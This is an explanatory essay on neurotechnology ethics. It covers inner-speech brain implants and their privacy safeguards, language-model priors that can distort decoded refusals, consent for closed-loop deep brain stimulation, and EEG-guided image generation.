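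Two participants then silently counted the shapes of a certain colour in a grid of a hundred. The decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. An ordinary language model could have produced this rise itself by putting "four" after "three" regardless of brain activity, so the researchers used one that was limited to number words and ignored their order.

The same two participants were also free to think about things like a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced an average of 22.3 words per attempt for one and 9.3 for the other, compared with 5.8 and 4.6 when they were told to clear their minds. Most of the output was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers did not publish the output, partly to protect the participants' privacy and partly because they could not tell whether it represented their thoughts. The words from the mind-clearing task could likewise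 have been stray thoughts or the decoder's inventions.

These leaks are fragments, but they threaten mental privacy because they bypass the filter that concerned Ienca and Andorno, which for a speaker is the decision to say something. Without that filter, a person could not privately try out an insult, a doubt or a plan to leave her husband before deciding whether she meant it.

### A silence label and a password

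Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to restore that decision. The first is for implants meant to decode attempted speech. When a person tries to speak, their average brain activity shifts in a way that depends little on the word. The shift appeared even in the man who could move only his eyes. The researchers trained a decoder on attempted and imagined speech but labelled all the imagined sentences as silence. The decoder learned to ignore them and still handled attempted speech about as well as before. They tested this on recordings but not yet in live use.

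An implant meant to decode inner speech needs a different safeguard, because labelling inner speech as silence would block the speech its user wants to produce. T12 therefore used an imagined password, "chittychittybangbang", which people seldom think of. The system suppressed all output until it detected the password. In 80 trials, half with the password and half without, it responded correctly in all but one (98.75 per cent). It was much less accurate at decoding the sentences that it let through, with an error rate of 43.45 per cent even with a vocabulary of 50 words.

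Eighty prompted trials don't show how reliably the password would work through a day of wandering thoughts. Once T12 has unlocked the system, the password cannot separate what she wants to say from a stray thought. If the software fails to recognise the password, she cannot speak. *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech BCIs (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), suggests combining a voluntary "push-to-talk" signal with a request for confirmation when the decoder is unsure or the message is important. For someone who can still move her eyes, a gaze-controlled switch would work independently of the speech decoder.

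Both safeguards control the implant's speech output, but neither stops it from recording. The system must process the signal continuously to detect the password. Kunz and colleagues decoded the free-thinking task afterwards from stored data, and anyone with such recordings and a decoder fitted to the same person could try to do the same. Khajehnejad and colleagues therefore want developers to record as little as possible and decode on the user's own device. Laws on neural data, such as those that followed Chile's court ruling, can limit what companies do with the recordings they keep.

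### How a language model can reverse a refusal

An implant can also give its user words that she did not choose. Brain signals are noisy, so several sentences may fit the same recording almost equally well. A decoder can choose between them by also considering how common each sentence is. The rule for combining the two is Bayes' theorem:

P(sentence | signal) ∝ P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

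The left side is the probability that the user meant a sentence, given the recorded signal. It is proportional to the probability of that signal if she meant that sentence, multiplied by the sentence's prior probability. The prior comes from the language model and doesn't depend on the new recording.

Suppose a nurse offers a woman a sedative, and she tries to say "I don't want it". The signal favours those words by 0.6 to 0.4, but the language model considers "I do want it" four times as likely. (The numbers are invented.)

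| Sentence | Support from the signal | Prior | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't want it | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.27 |
| I do want it | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.73 |

The device says "I do want it". The prior favours that sentence over the refusal by four to one, so the device would choose the refusal only if the signal favoured it by more than that. If the signal favoured the refusal by 0.9 to 0.1, for instance, the refusal would have a probability of about 0.69.

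The decoder is working as designed. If the numbers are accurate, someone who produces this signal wants the sedative 73 per cent of the time, so the decoder makes fewer mistakes with the prior than without it. But every remaining mistake turns a refusal into an acceptance. More generally, a prior works worst when people say something unexpected. A model trained on a user's past conversations might make her sound more like herself and still misstate what she means on the day she changes her mind. The usual error rate would barely reflect the problem, since only one word in four is wrong.

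In the study by Kunz and colleagues, the language model learned its priors from a large collection of web text. Developers can also adjust how much weight a prior gets. Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, give each candidate word a combined score:

score = (1 − α) × neural score + α × language-model score

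The weight α sets how much the ranking of words depends on the language model, from 0 (brain signal only) to 1 (language model only). The researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head, while 13 people listened to or imagined two poems. At α = 0, the decoder picked the right word 14.17 per cent of the time for listening and 7.05 per cent for imagining. A control decoder, trained with the brain signals matched to the wrong words, was right about 4 per cent of the time in both cases. Accuracy peaked at a higher α for imagined speech than for heard speech, because the brain signal was weaker and the decoder had to rely more on the language model.

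The two threats are connected because the further a decoder reaches into silent thought, the weaker its evidence is likely to be and the more of the sentence the language model has to supply. A fluent transcript of someone's private thoughts may therefore deserve less trust than a garbled one. Similarly, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) report in *Seeing Without Seeing* that researchers obtained convincing images from randomised brain data by generating many and selecting the best. A police officer who saw only the finished image or sentence might attribute to a suspect a thought he never had.

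### Whose words are they?

Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that an AI system that paraphrases its user, or predicts how her sentence will continue, becomes a co-author. They would call the result "co-expression" rather than transcription. They want users to be able to see how confident the decoder is, take back its output, and limit how much it completes. They also want developers to disclose how much of the output comes from the language model's priors.

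Researchers can estimate how much of the output comes from the language model by running it without any brain data and measuring how much it gets right. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), another review, describes a more telling test from a study that used functional MRI to reconstruct the meaning of language. When the researchers replaced the scores based on brain activity with random ones, decoding fell to chance, so the system depended on the brain signal even though it also had a strong language model.

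An average from such tests would help buyers and regulators compare devices, but it would not have helped the woman who refused the sedative. She needed a warning that her answer changed when the decoder applied the prior. A device could check each answer for such a change and ask her to confirm before it spoke. Constant checks would make conversation very slow, so it would make sense to reserve them for decisions like medical consent.

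If every listener sees the warning that software may have supplied some of the user's words, a relative who dislikes her decision could blame the software and ignore her. Showing her the doubtful sentence first lets her correct it before anyone else judges it. A sentence she has read and approved is hers in an important sense, even if the language model suggested half of it, just as people who accept a suggested phrase on their phones still answer for the message.

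### The voice an implant gives back

Most progress since 2025 has been with attempted speech. Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with ALS, has an implant that decodes his attempts to talk. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) describes a man with the disease using such a system at home, including for work, without researchers' support. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that the accuracy held over two years of daily use. Harrell communicated more than 1.9 million words over nearly two years, at about 56 words a minute, according to *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026). If one word in a hundred was wrong, the total would include about 19,000 errors. Harrell described being able to answer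 his daughter and connect with his wife as transformative.

Other devices are catching up. In September 2026, the neurotechnology company Paradromics announced that the first person with its fully implanted device, a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease, had used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone in words she chose herself. *Brain implant restores gestures, speech for some paralysis patients through virtual avatars* (Stoddard, 2026) describes a system that produces speech and gestures at the same time. *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) reports that the company's implant converts imagined speech into audible words in a patient's pre-illness voice.

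Decoders have also improved on the same brain data. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports an error rate of 10.22 per cent on a test that uses T12's attempted speech and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, down from 24.69 per cent for the previous system of its kind. The newer system includes a language model that can process audio. The review warns that such models may make the output more fluent but less faithful to what the speaker meant.

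A speech implant should be compared with the other options open to someone who cannot talk, such as spelling out words with her eyes or relying on a carer to guess. A decoder that occasionally gets a refusal wrong can still give her far more control over her life, as long as she can notice the mistake and correct it. Banning the decoding of inner speech would protect mental privacy but take away a method that all three users preferred to attempted speech. Cognitive liberty covers their choice to use it as well as their right to keep a thought to themselves. Imperfect safeguards are therefore still worth having, but the user should control them, and no doctor or company should be able to unlock the decoder for her.

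### What these decoders cannot do

Nobody can use this technology to read a passer-by's mind, because the systems with useful accuracy need electrodes surgically placed in or on the brain. They also need calibration, because the relationship between brain activity and words differs from person to person and drifts over time. Kunz and colleagues calibrated their inner-speech decoder with earlier recordings of attempted speech and up to an hour of prompted imagined speech. Participants had to cooperate by imagining the sentences they were shown, so someone who refused would provide no such examples. T12's experience with the arrows also suggests that people can hide some information by thinking in pictures.

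Calibration is becoming less of an obstacle. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe a decoder, trained jointly on six people, that adapted to a new user with fewer than 200 sentences and achieved an error rate below 7 per cent. This is good for patients, but it also means that a decoder may eventually need less cooperation from the person whose speech it decodes.

Methods without surgery are much less capable. In the MEG study, trained musicians imagined two poems the researchers already knew. The decoder chose from the words in those poems, using the known start and end times of each word. Functional MRI has recovered the gist of stories that people heard or imagined, but only after about 16 hours of scanning per person. EEG headsets are far easier to wear and can support coarser estimates, such as whether someone is satisfied with an image.

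Kunz and colleagues could not accurately decode complete, intelligible sentences from people thinking freely, even with electrodes in their brains. They say better recording technology might make this possible. Even then, a decoder would miss much of the thinking of people who often think without words, and perhaps thoughts that never become definite enough to write down.

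## Brain stimulation that adjusts itself

Deep-brain stimulation (DBS) changes brain activity directly, with current from implanted electrodes, whereas speech implants only record it. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that patients have received at least 300,000 DBS devices. Conventional devices deliver the same current all day and night. Newer ones work in a closed loop, measuring the patient's state, adjusting the stimulation in response, and measuring again. The patient agrees to the treatment as a whole, but nobody decides on the individual pulses.

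### From a reading to a pulse

A closed loop depends on a marker, some feature of brain activity that rises and falls with a symptom. In Parkinson's disease, the best-studied marker is the strength of beta waves in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps to control movement. Stronger beta waves generally go with worse movement symptoms. The device repeats four steps:

1. Electrodes record the marker.
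2. An algorithm compares it with a threshold that a clinician has set.
3. If the marker is above the threshold, the device delivers a burst of current or turns the current up.
4. The electrodes record the marker again, and the new reading determines what happens next.

Some devices have two thresholds. They raise the current when the marker is above the upper threshold, lower it when the marker is below the lower one, and otherwise keep it unchanged.

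*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes self-adjusting brain stimulation for a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. Several drug combinations and electroconvulsive therapy had failed. Surgeons first implanted ten temporary electrodes for ten days, during which she rated her symptoms 335 times. Fast "gamma" activity in her amygdala, a region involved in emotion, distinguished her worse periods from her better ones with 77 per cent accuracy. Stimulating a separate area in the brain's reward circuitry relieved her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials. The surgeons then implanted a permanent device, already approved for epilepsy, with one lead in the amygdala and one in the reward area.

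Whenever the gamma activity crossed the threshold, the device delivered six seconds of current. She could not feel the current at one milliamp, but she could at two, and on some trials at that level her symptoms responded less well. The device detected the marker 468 times on an average day, but the researchers capped treatment at 300 bursts a day, or half an hour of current, so that evening stimulation would not disturb her sleep. Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days of treatment, and several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission.

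The study had only one patient, and the clinicians who assessed her sometimes knew when she was receiving stimulation. Over two months, her symptoms and the number of detections rose and fell together, which is good evidence that the device was tracking her mood but weaker evidence that the stimulation caused her recovery. In *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, Krystal, Chang and colleagues describe two earlier trials that compared continuous stimulation with a sham treatment. In one, with 29 patients, 20 per cent responded to real stimulation and 14 per cent to the sham. In the other, with 90 patients, the figures were 20 and 17 per cent. Krystal and colleagues see these failures as a reason to choose the site and timing for each patient. The failures are also a reason to wait for a controlled trial before concluding from one patient's recovery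 that the personalized treatment works.

### Parkinson's disease first, psychiatry later

The US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes it as the first commercial closed-loop DBS system to be approved. Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association* (2025) calls the system's main trial the largest and longest of its kind.

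That trial, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. Those who tolerated both adaptive modes spent 30 days in each, without knowing which was which. The goal was for at least half of them to keep most of their good time, meaning the hours each day when their symptoms were under control and they had no troublesome involuntary movements. In the mode with two thresholds, 91 per cent lost less than two hours of good time compared with continuous stimulation, as did 79 per cent in the mode with one threshold. The researchers chose the two-hour limit after the fact, and the participants knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation. The trial therefore shows that adaptive stimulation is tolerable and roughly as good as continuous stimulation, but gives only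 tentative evidence that it is better.

A smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, followed eight patients at home. As a group, they reported better well-being on adaptive stimulation, and six chose to keep it. However, they knew which type of stimulation they were getting, and only three improved clearly as individuals. Fleeting and colleagues report that clinicians needed about seven sessions per patient to get the settings right, partly because the strength of beta waves drifts over weeks and the patient's movements can disturb the signal.

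Psychiatric research is much further behind. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a review, found five closed-loop studies published between 2021 and 2024, none with more than five participants. Two concerned obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and the others depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and binge eating. Krystal and colleagues list six participants in the San Francisco trial that treated the woman with depression, but give no overall results. The trial's researchers plan to include 12 people and expect to finish the main phase in 2030. A sister trial for bipolar depression is recruiting, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*. In a trial for OCD, researchers have used temporary electrodes to map the brains of 12 patients. Fleeting and colleagues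 report that the most effective site and the marker differed between the first four patients.

Larger psychiatric trials still use stimulation that does not adjust automatically to brain activity. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, published in November 2025, reports on 26 people with depression that other treatments had not relieved. Half responded and 35 per cent reached remission, but all of them knew they were receiving stimulation during the phase that produced these figures.

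### Who chooses the target

A self-adjusting stimulator, like a thermostat, needs someone to set its target, and in the depression study several people shared that choice. The patient's ratings determined which of her states counted as bad. She also influenced where the current went, because she preferred stimulation at one pair of contacts, which she found pleasant and energising. The researchers chose the rating scales, the threshold and the daily cap, but they could use only markers that the manufacturer's hardware could detect within a few seconds.

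The target is rarely controversial in Parkinson's disease, because patients and neurologists both want the shaking to stop. Mood is harder because the device responds to a brain signal whatever its cause. If the patient's father died, the device might weaken grief that she had good reason to feel and wanted to feel. Nobody knows whether grief would raise the same gamma activity in her. If it did, only she could say whether the device should treat it, and she would need a way to pause the device.

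Self-adjusting stimulation can also target how a person makes choices. Fleeting and colleagues describe work by the psychiatrist Valerie Voon and her collaborators, who recorded from the subthalamic nucleus of people with Parkinson's disease while they played a card game that involved risk. Slow "theta" activity at the moment of decision predicted what they would choose. The researchers then built a loop that gave one second of stimulation whenever theta activity rose about two standard deviations above its resting level. In nine patients, this led to more cautious choices than no stimulation. Such a loop might help a compulsive gambler, but it might also make someone abandon a carefully considered business plan, because a threshold for theta activity cannot separate foolish risks from sensible ones.

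### What patients say about themselves

The woman in the depression study, known publicly as Sarah, said the device had let her return to her "best self" (Brain & Behavior Research Foundation, *Positive Preliminary Results in Highly Personalized Deep-Brain Stimulation Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression*). *Personalized brain stimulation could treat untreatable depression* (Freeman, 2021) adds that she could finally use skills she had learned in therapy. Both remarks concern authenticity, the sense that one's feelings and actions are one's own. Because her illness began in childhood, she had no healthy adult self to return to. She seems to have meant a self she valued, which a test of authenticity based only on resemblance to her former self would miss.

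Other patients have mixed feelings. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* draws on interviews with six patients and five caregivers before surgery and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with who they had been before their illness but still far from who they wanted to be. Their relationships improved in many ways, although families had to adjust to someone who no longer needed the same care. Every patient had trouble recharging the implant.

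In *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had received DBS for Parkinson's disease. Reports of lost identity have worried ethicists for years, but there is little agreement about how common such changes are. Gilbert later led a team that reviewed the evidence and argued that ethicists had created a speculative "bubble". According to *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, the team found personality changes in 21 of 64 papers and judged the evidence significant in only eight of them. These figures count papers, so they don't measure the share of patients affected.

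In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked people with Parkinson's disease before surgery to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour, kindness or independence. Each patient and someone close to them rated how strongly the patient showed these characteristics, before surgery and again 6 and 12 months afterwards. Of the 49 patients who completed the study, 23 showed a clear increase in at least one characteristic and 4 a clear decrease. The ratings by the people close to them were similar. These results are reassuring about the losses patients fear most, but ratings of valued traits could not show whether someone had acquired a new and unwelcome one.

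Such changes do occur. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, mentions patients with Parkinson's disease who developed hypersexuality or became more apathetic. It is often unclear whether stimulation caused the changes, since doctors may change a patient's drugs after surgery and the disease continues to progress. For this reason Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, doubt that the trials Gilbert's team called for could settle whether stimulation directly changes personality. They think concern about personality changes should be reduced but not dismissed. A December 2025 review, *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, describes such changes as uncommon and usually mild and temporary. That seems the best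 reading of the evidence on continuous stimulation, but too few people have received closed-loop stimulation for psychiatric disorders to say whether it applies to them.

In psychiatry, changing how someone thinks may be the purpose of the treatment. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that stimulation can suppress unwanted thoughts and so help people with OCD act more in line with their own desires. A clinician who recorded every change in personality as a side effect would therefore count some successful treatments as harmful. It makes more sense to ask patients before surgery which changes they hope for and which they would regard as a loss.

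### Agreeing once to thousands of pulses

Sarah's device could deliver about 110,000 bursts a year. She could not feel them, and none of them gave her a reason to feel better, so each one bypassed deliberation. Yet she had deliberated about the treatment and given written consent. People often arrange in advance for influences that will work without further thought. A smoker who asks his wife to hide his cigarettes does not want her to check with him each time he craves one. Cognitive liberty, understood as a freedom to use technology, covers such arrangements. If the law required a new decision before every burst, Sarah would have to decide up to 300 times a day and would lose the treatment she had chosen.

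Depression can also interfere with deliberation. If Sarah could use her therapy skills only after the device had relieved her symptoms, the device increased her ability to think for herself, even though its pulses did not work by giving her reasons. In that case, her choice was an exercise of cognitive liberty, provided that her consent covered what the device did.

Consent given in advance covers only what the person understood. Sarah agreed to treatment for depression as she and the researchers had measured it. If a software update made the device also respond to ordinary irritability, she would need to consent again. She was better informed than most patients because she had felt the effects of stimulation for days before surgeons implanted the permanent device. But the researchers did not tell her where or how strongly they were stimulating, so that her expectations would not distort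 the results. A volunteer can accept such secrecy for a study, but it would be hard to justify in ordinary care.

Patients must also be able to change their minds. DBS is reversible in that a doctor can turn off the current, but the current may influence the patient's opinion of the treatment. A patient who feels content because of the device may approve of it for that reason. Turning it off before asking her would not make her judgment neutral, since severe depression might return and make any treatment seem pointless. Doctors could ask her at different times and device settings, and give most weight to an answer that stays the same. She should also have a way to pause the device herself where that is medically safe.

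A patient's freedom to keep using an implant depends on the manufacturer. Fleeting and colleagues explain that when a trial ends, insurers may refuse to pay for maintaining a device because it is still experimental, and the company may stop making compatible parts or go out of business. A patient whose battery runs out could lose the recovery that the implant gave her. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* cites Medtronic's Summit RC+S, which researchers used for Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and psychiatric disorders until the company discontinued it. In a US survey that Fleeting and colleagues cite, 77 per cent of people disagreed that participants alone should be responsible for maintaining a device that had helped them. A consent form can only warn of this danger, but trial sponsors could reduce it by setting aside money, before the first operation, for batteries, repairs and removal.

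The most difficult case is a patient who consented to the device but later changes her mind. Suppose a woman writes that if she ever asks doctors to turn her device off, they should treat the request as a symptom and ignore it. Five years later, she says that the calm it gives her does not feel like her own and that she would rather risk depression. If she understands what may happen, her present refusal should count for more than the old instruction. Otherwise, people could use their cognitive liberty to sign away their right to exercise it later.

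The stimulation itself could also cause a patient to disagree about its level. Some of the researchers interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* worried that stimulation for OCD could cause mania, or its milder form, hypomania. They also described how hard it is to treat patients who do not recognise that their mental state is harming them. Such a patient might insist on keeping the current high. Lowering it for a while, with medical supervision, would remove an influence she never agreed to, since she asked for relief from OCD, not elation. A demand for more stimulation therefore deserves less protection than a refusal of it.

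### Training a preference without revealing the aim

Sarah knew what her pulses were for, though she could not feel them. With decoded neurofeedback, by contrast, people can notice every signal without knowing its purpose. In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region Led to Opposite Emotional States* (2016), Shibata and colleagues used this method to change how much people liked certain faces.

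Participants first rated faces while a functional MRI scanner recorded activity in the cingulate cortex, a region involved in emotion. Software learned which patterns of activity went with liking a face and which with disliking it. During training, participants saw faces they had rated as neutral and tried to make a disc on the screen grow, using any mental effort they chose. A larger disc earned them more money. The disc grew when brain activity resembled the pattern for liking in one group of 12 and the pattern for disliking in another group of 12. The researchers told neither group about this connection.

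Afterwards, the first group liked the faces more on average than before, and the second group liked them less. These preferences were mild, so the experiment does not show that training could turn love into hatred. The groups were small, and the research team included people who had invented the method. Koizumi and colleagues used the method in another 2016 experiment to weaken fears that participants had learned in the laboratory. That result supports the general method but does not replicate the finding about faces. To replicate it, an independent team would need to train a larger group, with experimenters who did not know which participants were learning to like the faces.

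If the finding is sound, influence can bypass deliberation even when no current enters the brain. The participants saw the disc, wanted the reward and worked for it, but could not consider whether they wanted their preferences to change. They had consented to brain training only in general terms. For now, secret use is impractical because the method requires an MRI scanner and a cooperative participant.

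### When a closed loop should be illegal

Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, proposes a presumptive prohibition on non-consensual closed loops, meaning that they would be illegal unless someone could justify a narrow exception. The rule applies only if all of these elements are present:

- the system uses a person's signals, behaviour or interactions to produce or update an estimate of their mental state;
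- it uses that estimate to select or substantially alter an intervention, with no independent human decision in between;
- the intervention acts on the person's body, medical treatment, ability to communicate, or the setting in which they make an important choice;
- it is capable of substantially constraining, overriding, inducing or redirecting what they do, say or choose, or their treatment;
- the person has not given valid, specific and revocable permission.

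The rule requires a substantial effect as well as adaptation, because much harmless software measures people and adjusts to them. Horiuchi excludes ordinary changes to a screen's layout or pacing, general safety alerts, and accessibility tools that respond to a user's commands. Without the substantial-effect requirement, the rule would treat an app that enlarges its text for a distracted reader like an implant that alters her mood. The table applies the proposal to that app and to the cases above.

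| Case | Estimate of a mental state | Substantial effect | Valid permission | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah's implant | Yes, how depressed she is | Yes | Yes | Permitted, with safeguards |
| The same implant, left on after she withdraws consent | Yes | Yes | No | Presumptively prohibited |
| A Parkinson's implant that a clinic switches to adaptive mode without asking | Doubtful, since beta waves mainly indicate movement symptoms | Yes | No | Possibly outside the rule |
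| Text that grows when a reader seems distracted | Yes | No | No | Outside the prohibition |
| Face-preference training | Yes | Doubtful, since little depends on liking a face | Incomplete, because the aim was hidden | Probably not prohibited |

The Parkinson's case exposes a weakness in Horiuchi's scheme, which covers estimates of how people think, feel or control their actions but excludes raw physiological measurements. A company could argue that beta waves are raw measurements. Medical law would still forbid the clinic to act without consent, but the new rule might add no further protection, even though the change could affect the patient's mood as well as her movements.

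Even with permission, Horiuchi would require companies to have independent safety checks, an emergency stop and a safe way to shut the device down for any loop that could cause serious and lasting harm. If a patient lacked the capacity to consent to a loop, a legal representative could authorise one that was limited in purpose and no more restrictive than necessary, with independent review of any serious effects. In an emergency, doctors might act first, but only for a limited time, and an outside authority with the power to stop the treatment would have to review it promptly.

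## An image generator guided by its user's brain signals

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop image generator that keeps redrawing a picture until the user's brain activity suggests satisfaction. The researchers designed it for people who have trouble speaking or typing, such as those with ALS, and did not test persuasion. It still raises a question about mental autonomy, because it acts on the user's judgment of the picture before the user has expressed it.

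### Draw, check, redraw

The loop has five steps:

1. The generator makes an image from a written prompt.
2. The user looks at the image while the system records EEG.
3. A decoder estimates from the recording how likely it is that the user is satisfied.
4. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps the image and stops.
5. Otherwise, a language model that can also interpret images compares the picture with the original prompt and rewrites the prompt. The generator then tries again, up to five times.

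The EEG supplies only a yes or a no. It cannot indicate that the dog should have been brown, so the language model has to guess what went wrong.

To train the decoder, the researchers recorded ten healthy volunteers with a 64-channel EEG system. Each volunteer completed 130 trials. In each one, they read a prompt, saw an image made from it, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. They then rated the image again, and the researchers discarded trials in which the two answers differed. The best decoder, adapted from a model trained on a large collection of other EEG recordings, was right 80.68 per cent of the time on a set with equal numbers of satisfying and unsatisfying images.

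That was an easier task than reading someone's taste. Discarding the inconsistent answers removed many of the images people had mixed feelings about. The volunteers also didn't write the prompts. GPT-4o did, and it often included details that were easy to get wrong, such as an exact number of objects. Someone who counts six ice cubes when the prompt specified seven has noticed an error, but may still like the picture.

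Decoding worked best one to two seconds before the button press and got worse just before it. Removing the electrodes over the front of the head reduced accuracy most, and removing those over the movement areas reduced it least. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the decoder detected the evaluation rather than the preparation to press. That is a reasonable reading, but people can take a second or two to press a button after making up their minds, so the timing does not show that the decoder detected the volunteers' judgments before they were aware of them.

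### When half the acceptances are wrong

Suppose the decoder is right 80 per cent of the time for both good and bad images. If half of a hundred images satisfy the user, it accepts 40 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones, so 80 per cent of its acceptances are correct. If only one image in five satisfies her, it accepts 16 of the 20 good ones and 16 of the 80 bad ones, so only half are correct. With g as the share of images that satisfy the user, the general formula is:

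correct share of acceptances = 0.8g ÷ (0.8g + 0.2(1 − g))

The table adds the share of first attempts that satisfied people for two of the generators in the study.

| Images that satisfy the user | Good images accepted, per 100 shown | Bad images accepted, per 100 shown | Acceptances that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (GPT-4o Image) | 52 | 7 | 88% |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 20% | 16 | 16 | 50% |
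| 3% (Stable Diffusion XL) | 3 | 19 | 12% |

The decoder is equally accurate in every row, but when a generator makes more bad images, the decoder accepts more of them by mistake. Its acceptances are therefore least reliable with the generators that most need correcting. A higher threshold would reduce wrong acceptances, but the system would then redraw more images that the user already liked.

Either mistake does little harm when the output is a picture. But a patient with a severe motor impairment who relied on the yes-or-no signal to answer a carer's questions would be misunderstood about one time in five, and nobody in the study had such an impairment. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the signal a "high-reliability confirmation channel" for these patients.

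### Did the brain signal improve the pictures?

Five people judged the final images, and satisfaction rose for all seven generators. It went from 3 to 28 per cent with Stable Diffusion XL, from 65 to 92 per cent with GPT-4o Image, and from 58 to 95 per cent with Doubao Seedream 4.0.

The researchers did not compare this with a loop that rewrote prompts without EEG. A language model told to check a picture against its prompt might well find the missing ice cube by itself, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the brain signal.

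The result for Doubao Seedream 4.0 is also better than expected from a decoder that is 80 per cent accurate. About 42 in every 100 of the generator's first images were unsatisfying. A decoder that wrongly accepted a fifth of these would let through about eight. The loop stops at the first acceptance, so at least eight of the final images should have been unsatisfying, but fewer than five were. This could be chance, or the decoder may have been better at recognising bad images than good ones. The generator's average rating rose only slightly, from 4.13 to 4.23 out of five.

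### A reaction and a considered view

Suppose a teacher asks for a picture of a surgeon for a classroom poster. The first image shows a woman, which briefly looks wrong to the teacher because she is used to seeing men in the role. If asked, she would keep the picture, because she wants her pupils to have broader expectations than she grew up with. A system that responds to her first reaction might replace the picture before she has thought about this.

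The teacher's reaction does reveal something about her, but she doesn't endorse it. Ordinarily she could notice it, decide it was a bad reason to reject the picture, and say nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) treats it as an advantage that the brain's responses to perceived errors are "automatically and involuntarily generated", since a robot can learn from them without interrupting anyone. But because these responses are involuntary, people also can't hold back the ones they disagree with.

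Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, found a gap between reacting to a statement and agreeing with it. They recorded EEG from 13 people, chosen for their similar views on issues such as racism and women's rights. The participants read statements one word at a time, and the last word determined each statement's moral position. One statement was that women in Iran deserve more "independence", and another was that Iranian women who don't cover their heads should be "imprisoned".

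A decoder could distinguish these morally charged words from neutral ones with 78 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy in distinguishing readers' agreement from disagreement was 49 per cent, about chance. The first result may partly reflect the study's design, because the charged words ended their sentences and the neutral ones came earlier. A chatbot with such a decoder might detect which subjects stir a user but not what she thinks about them, which would be enough to provoke her but not to represent her views.

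Satisfaction seems easier to detect, at least when it is strong. Park, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs*, recorded 30 people reading chatbot answers and decoded their satisfaction with 81 per cent accuracy. However, the decoder only had to separate "very satisfied" from "very dissatisfied", and they had trained it on other recordings from the same people. They warn against treating the figure as an estimate of accuracy in real use.

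### Decoders in a spoken conversation

Brain signals are harder to decode when a person is talking to an AI than when they are looking at a picture. *Large Language Models for EEG* (Babu, Mathew and Vinod, 2025) explains that EEG picks up eye movements and muscle activity along with brain signals. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether decoders trained on simple laboratory tasks still work in conversation, using four participants, two for workload and two for agreement.

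The workload decoder was trained on data from two people as they alternated between subtraction and rest. The same two people then competed in a spelling contest run by an AI voice agent, with words that ranged from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism". For one of them, estimated workload rose steadily as the words became harder. For the other, it rose until about the seventh of ten rounds and then fell, with no statistically significant trend overall. The researchers suggest that he may have disengaged when the words became too difficult. The decoder therefore transferred clearly to the spelling task in only one person, and the rise in the first person's estimated workload could instead reflect growing fatigue.

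The agreement decoder did not transfer from cursor movements to sentences. The researchers trained it on brain signals from two people watching a cursor jump towards or away from a target, and it distinguished the two kinds of jump with 67 per cent accuracy for one person and 64 per cent for the other. An AI agent then gave the same people sentences with expected or odd endings, such as "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold". The decoder's output fluctuated throughout and showed no clear response to the final words, so the researchers did not analyse it further.

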